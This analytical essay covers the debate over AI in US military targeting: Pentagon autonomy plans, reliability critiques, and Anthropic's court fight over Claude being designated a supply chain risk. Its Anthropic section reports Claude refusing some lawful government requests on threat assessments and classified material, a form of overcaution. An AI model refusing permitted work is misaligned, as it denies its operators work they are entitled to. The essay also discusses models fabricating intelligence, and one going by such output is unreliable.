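Defence officials argue that some decisions leave no time for a person to check anything. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes one of his examples, a space-based interceptor that might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, before the missile releases decoys.

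The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine states that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

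The argument is strong for missile defence, but it does not apply to most decisions based on written intelligence. A merchant ship takes days to cross an ocean, and in the Chinese ship case officials had time to re-read the report even after aircraft were in the air. An interceptor also relies on sensors, so its typical errors differ from those of a chatbot that invents a ship's cargo. Michael himself said that policy has to account for different levels of risk, which could mean more autonomy for interceptors and stricter checks before boarding a ship.

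Officials also say that people remain responsible for what they order. This gives commanders a reason to insist on good checks, but it does not help them recognise a fabrication in a report that looks like any other, and they may simply take the blame if they act on it.

Some supporters of the military build-up also worry about the pace. Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the May hearing, pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. She said it was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate".

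### The argument that models are too unreliable

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on 16 September on the humanitarian implications of military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Experiments on automation bias support this warning, since people often abandon a correct judgement when a machine disagrees.

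Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that general-purpose models are themselves too inaccurate and too easy to manipulate for military targeting. Her case is strongest where a model has no fixed task. Engineers can test a braking system against a specification, but a chatbot may answer questions about cargo one day and a militia's leadership the next. As the surveillance video studies showed, an error rate measured on one kind of material may be several times too low for another.

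This leaves room for some military uses of a general model. An agency could restrict a model to one task, such as extracting cargo details from manifests, and test it on real documents. Khlaaf's objection would then be weaker, although an adversary could still design documents to mislead the model.

The claim that review can't keep pace is harder to assess. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a court filing that the Maven targeting system had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. That is about one every three minutes, but ten review teams working around the clock could give each target about half an hour, and 100 teams nearly five hours. To judge from this rate whether reviews were rushed, one would also need to know how many people reviewed targets and what evidence they could open.

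### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops Claude, relaxed its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

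According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece critical of such restrictions, Anthropic gave a different reason for each prohibition. The company argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Better models would weaken the first objection but might strengthen the second, because a more accurate system could follow more people.

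The Pentagon replied that commanders could not depend on a model that might not perform a lawful task when they needed it to. According to the court record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says Anthropic later resolved those problems.

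In its argument about weapons, Anthropic worries that the model's output will be wrong, while the Pentagon worries that the model will refuse to produce any. A refusal can be harmful in an emergency, but an officer can see that it has happened and, if she has enough time, use another tool or do the work by hand. If the model fabricates an answer instead, she has no reason to look for an alternative.

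The June memorandum addresses the Pentagon's worry by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that US forces depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The text itself refers to companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and it allows exceptions of up to a year.

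In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

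According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns the company's actions, not its motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" in the law too broadly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief, MeriTalk reports in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and justified it afterwards, and that developers may avoid safeguards that can get them blacklisted. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ.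 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing.

The case is about whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, so the ruling will not settle whether any model is accurate enough to choose targets. Anthropic's prohibition also would not have prevented the kind of error in the Chinese ship case, where people were involved at every step. The Decoder cites reports that Claude helped suggest targets on the first day of the war with Iran, one day after Hegseth's deadline. A ban on fully autonomous weapons allows such use as long as people make the decisions, even if their review is nominal.

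### Choosing what to compare with

Much of the disagreement is about what an AI system's errors should be compared with. The customs example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the authority has enough staff to read 1,000 of the 10,000 manifests by hand each day, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. On average, the officers would find one of the ten prohibited cargoes. The table leaves out staff costs and assumes that the officers never send a crew to a harmless ship, that a missed cargo costs $5,000, and that a false inspection costs $2,000.

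| Option | Cargoes missed per day | False inspections per day | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Pipeline with an automatic check | 1.2 | 1.5 | about $9,000 |
| Pipeline without a check | 1 | 6 | $17,000 |
| Officers reading 1,000 manifests | 9 | 0 | $45,000 |
| No inspections | 10 | 0 | $50,000 |

Perfection is a poor baseline for port inspections because it would rule out the human officers as well as the pipeline. The case for requiring it is stronger when errors kill people. A maximum rate for such errors, like the limits on critical errors described earlier, could apply equally to people and machines.

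Human analysts under the same pressure are a better comparison, and the officials have a good point here. People, not models, were responsible for the known errors in the Minab strike and for some of those in Birmingham, so people who replace an AI system can be expected to make errors too.

However, comparing error rates can mislead if AI also increases the number of reports. Suppose analysts write 100 reports a week and 2% are wrong, so commanders receive two wrong reports. If AI lets the same analysts write 1,000 reports a week with an error rate of 1%, commanders receive ten wrong reports, even though the error rate has halved. The extra true reports may be worth the extra errors, but only if someone has time to use them properly.

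The time pressure on analysts is also partly a choice, since under the new targeting doctrine AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". If AI produces more targets and leaves analysts less time for each, their hurried work is a poor baseline for judging AI. A fairer comparison would include analysts who have as much time as they would without AI.

Officials often weigh the risk of acting against the risk of not acting, since an undetected threat can also kill people. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo about defences against drones. The memo tells commanders to consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. It concerns equipment rather than AI-written intelligence, but it applies the same reasoning, which makes sense when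 a drone is approaching a base.

For a boarding, the comparison depends on how likely the report is to be true. Let *q* be that probability, *G* the harm that a justified boarding prevents and *L* the harm of a mistaken one. Acting is better than doing nothing when

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

With the arbitrary values of $100 million for *L* and $1 billion for *G*, acting is better if *q* is above about 9%. For an unverified chatbot report of a cargo as rare as nuclear components, *q* might well be lower. Someone who thinks *G* is $100 billion would board the ship even if *q* were only 0.1%. People can therefore agree about the model's reliability and still disagree about whether to board the ship.

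But the military can usually check the manifest first. If this takes an hour and the ship will still be within reach, checking does little harm compared with either mistake. Officials who want to act without a check therefore need to show that the delay itself would be harmful, as they can for an interceptor.

### The data that each side would need

To support the claim that AI helps analysts under pressure, the Pentagon could run a trial on past cases with known outcomes. One group of analysts would use AI, a second would work without it to the same deadline, and a third would work without it but with more time. The trial would need to count false findings, missed findings and finished reports in each group. As with the manifests, distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 reports per group. Officials would also need records of real decisions in which an hour's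 delay changed the outcome, because otherwise they are assuming that speed matters.

To support their case, critics would need data on how often models fabricate information in real intelligence work. To establish that human review can't keep pace, they would need logs of how long reviewers spent on each target and which sources they opened. They would also need to know how often strikes that relied on AI harmed civilians, compared with other strikes. Oliverio notes that data on civilian harm are missing.

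Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would be easier to test if the company specified the error rate, on a defined task, at which it would drop the objection. The Pentagon could publish the error rate at which it would stop using a system. Testing the Pentagon's objection to Claude would also require a count of Claude's refusals, including how many delayed an operation.

Where these records exist, the Pentagon holds most of them. The White House memorandum gave defence and intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It allows them to classify the methods, and if they did, outsiders could not judge whether the tests measure fabrication.
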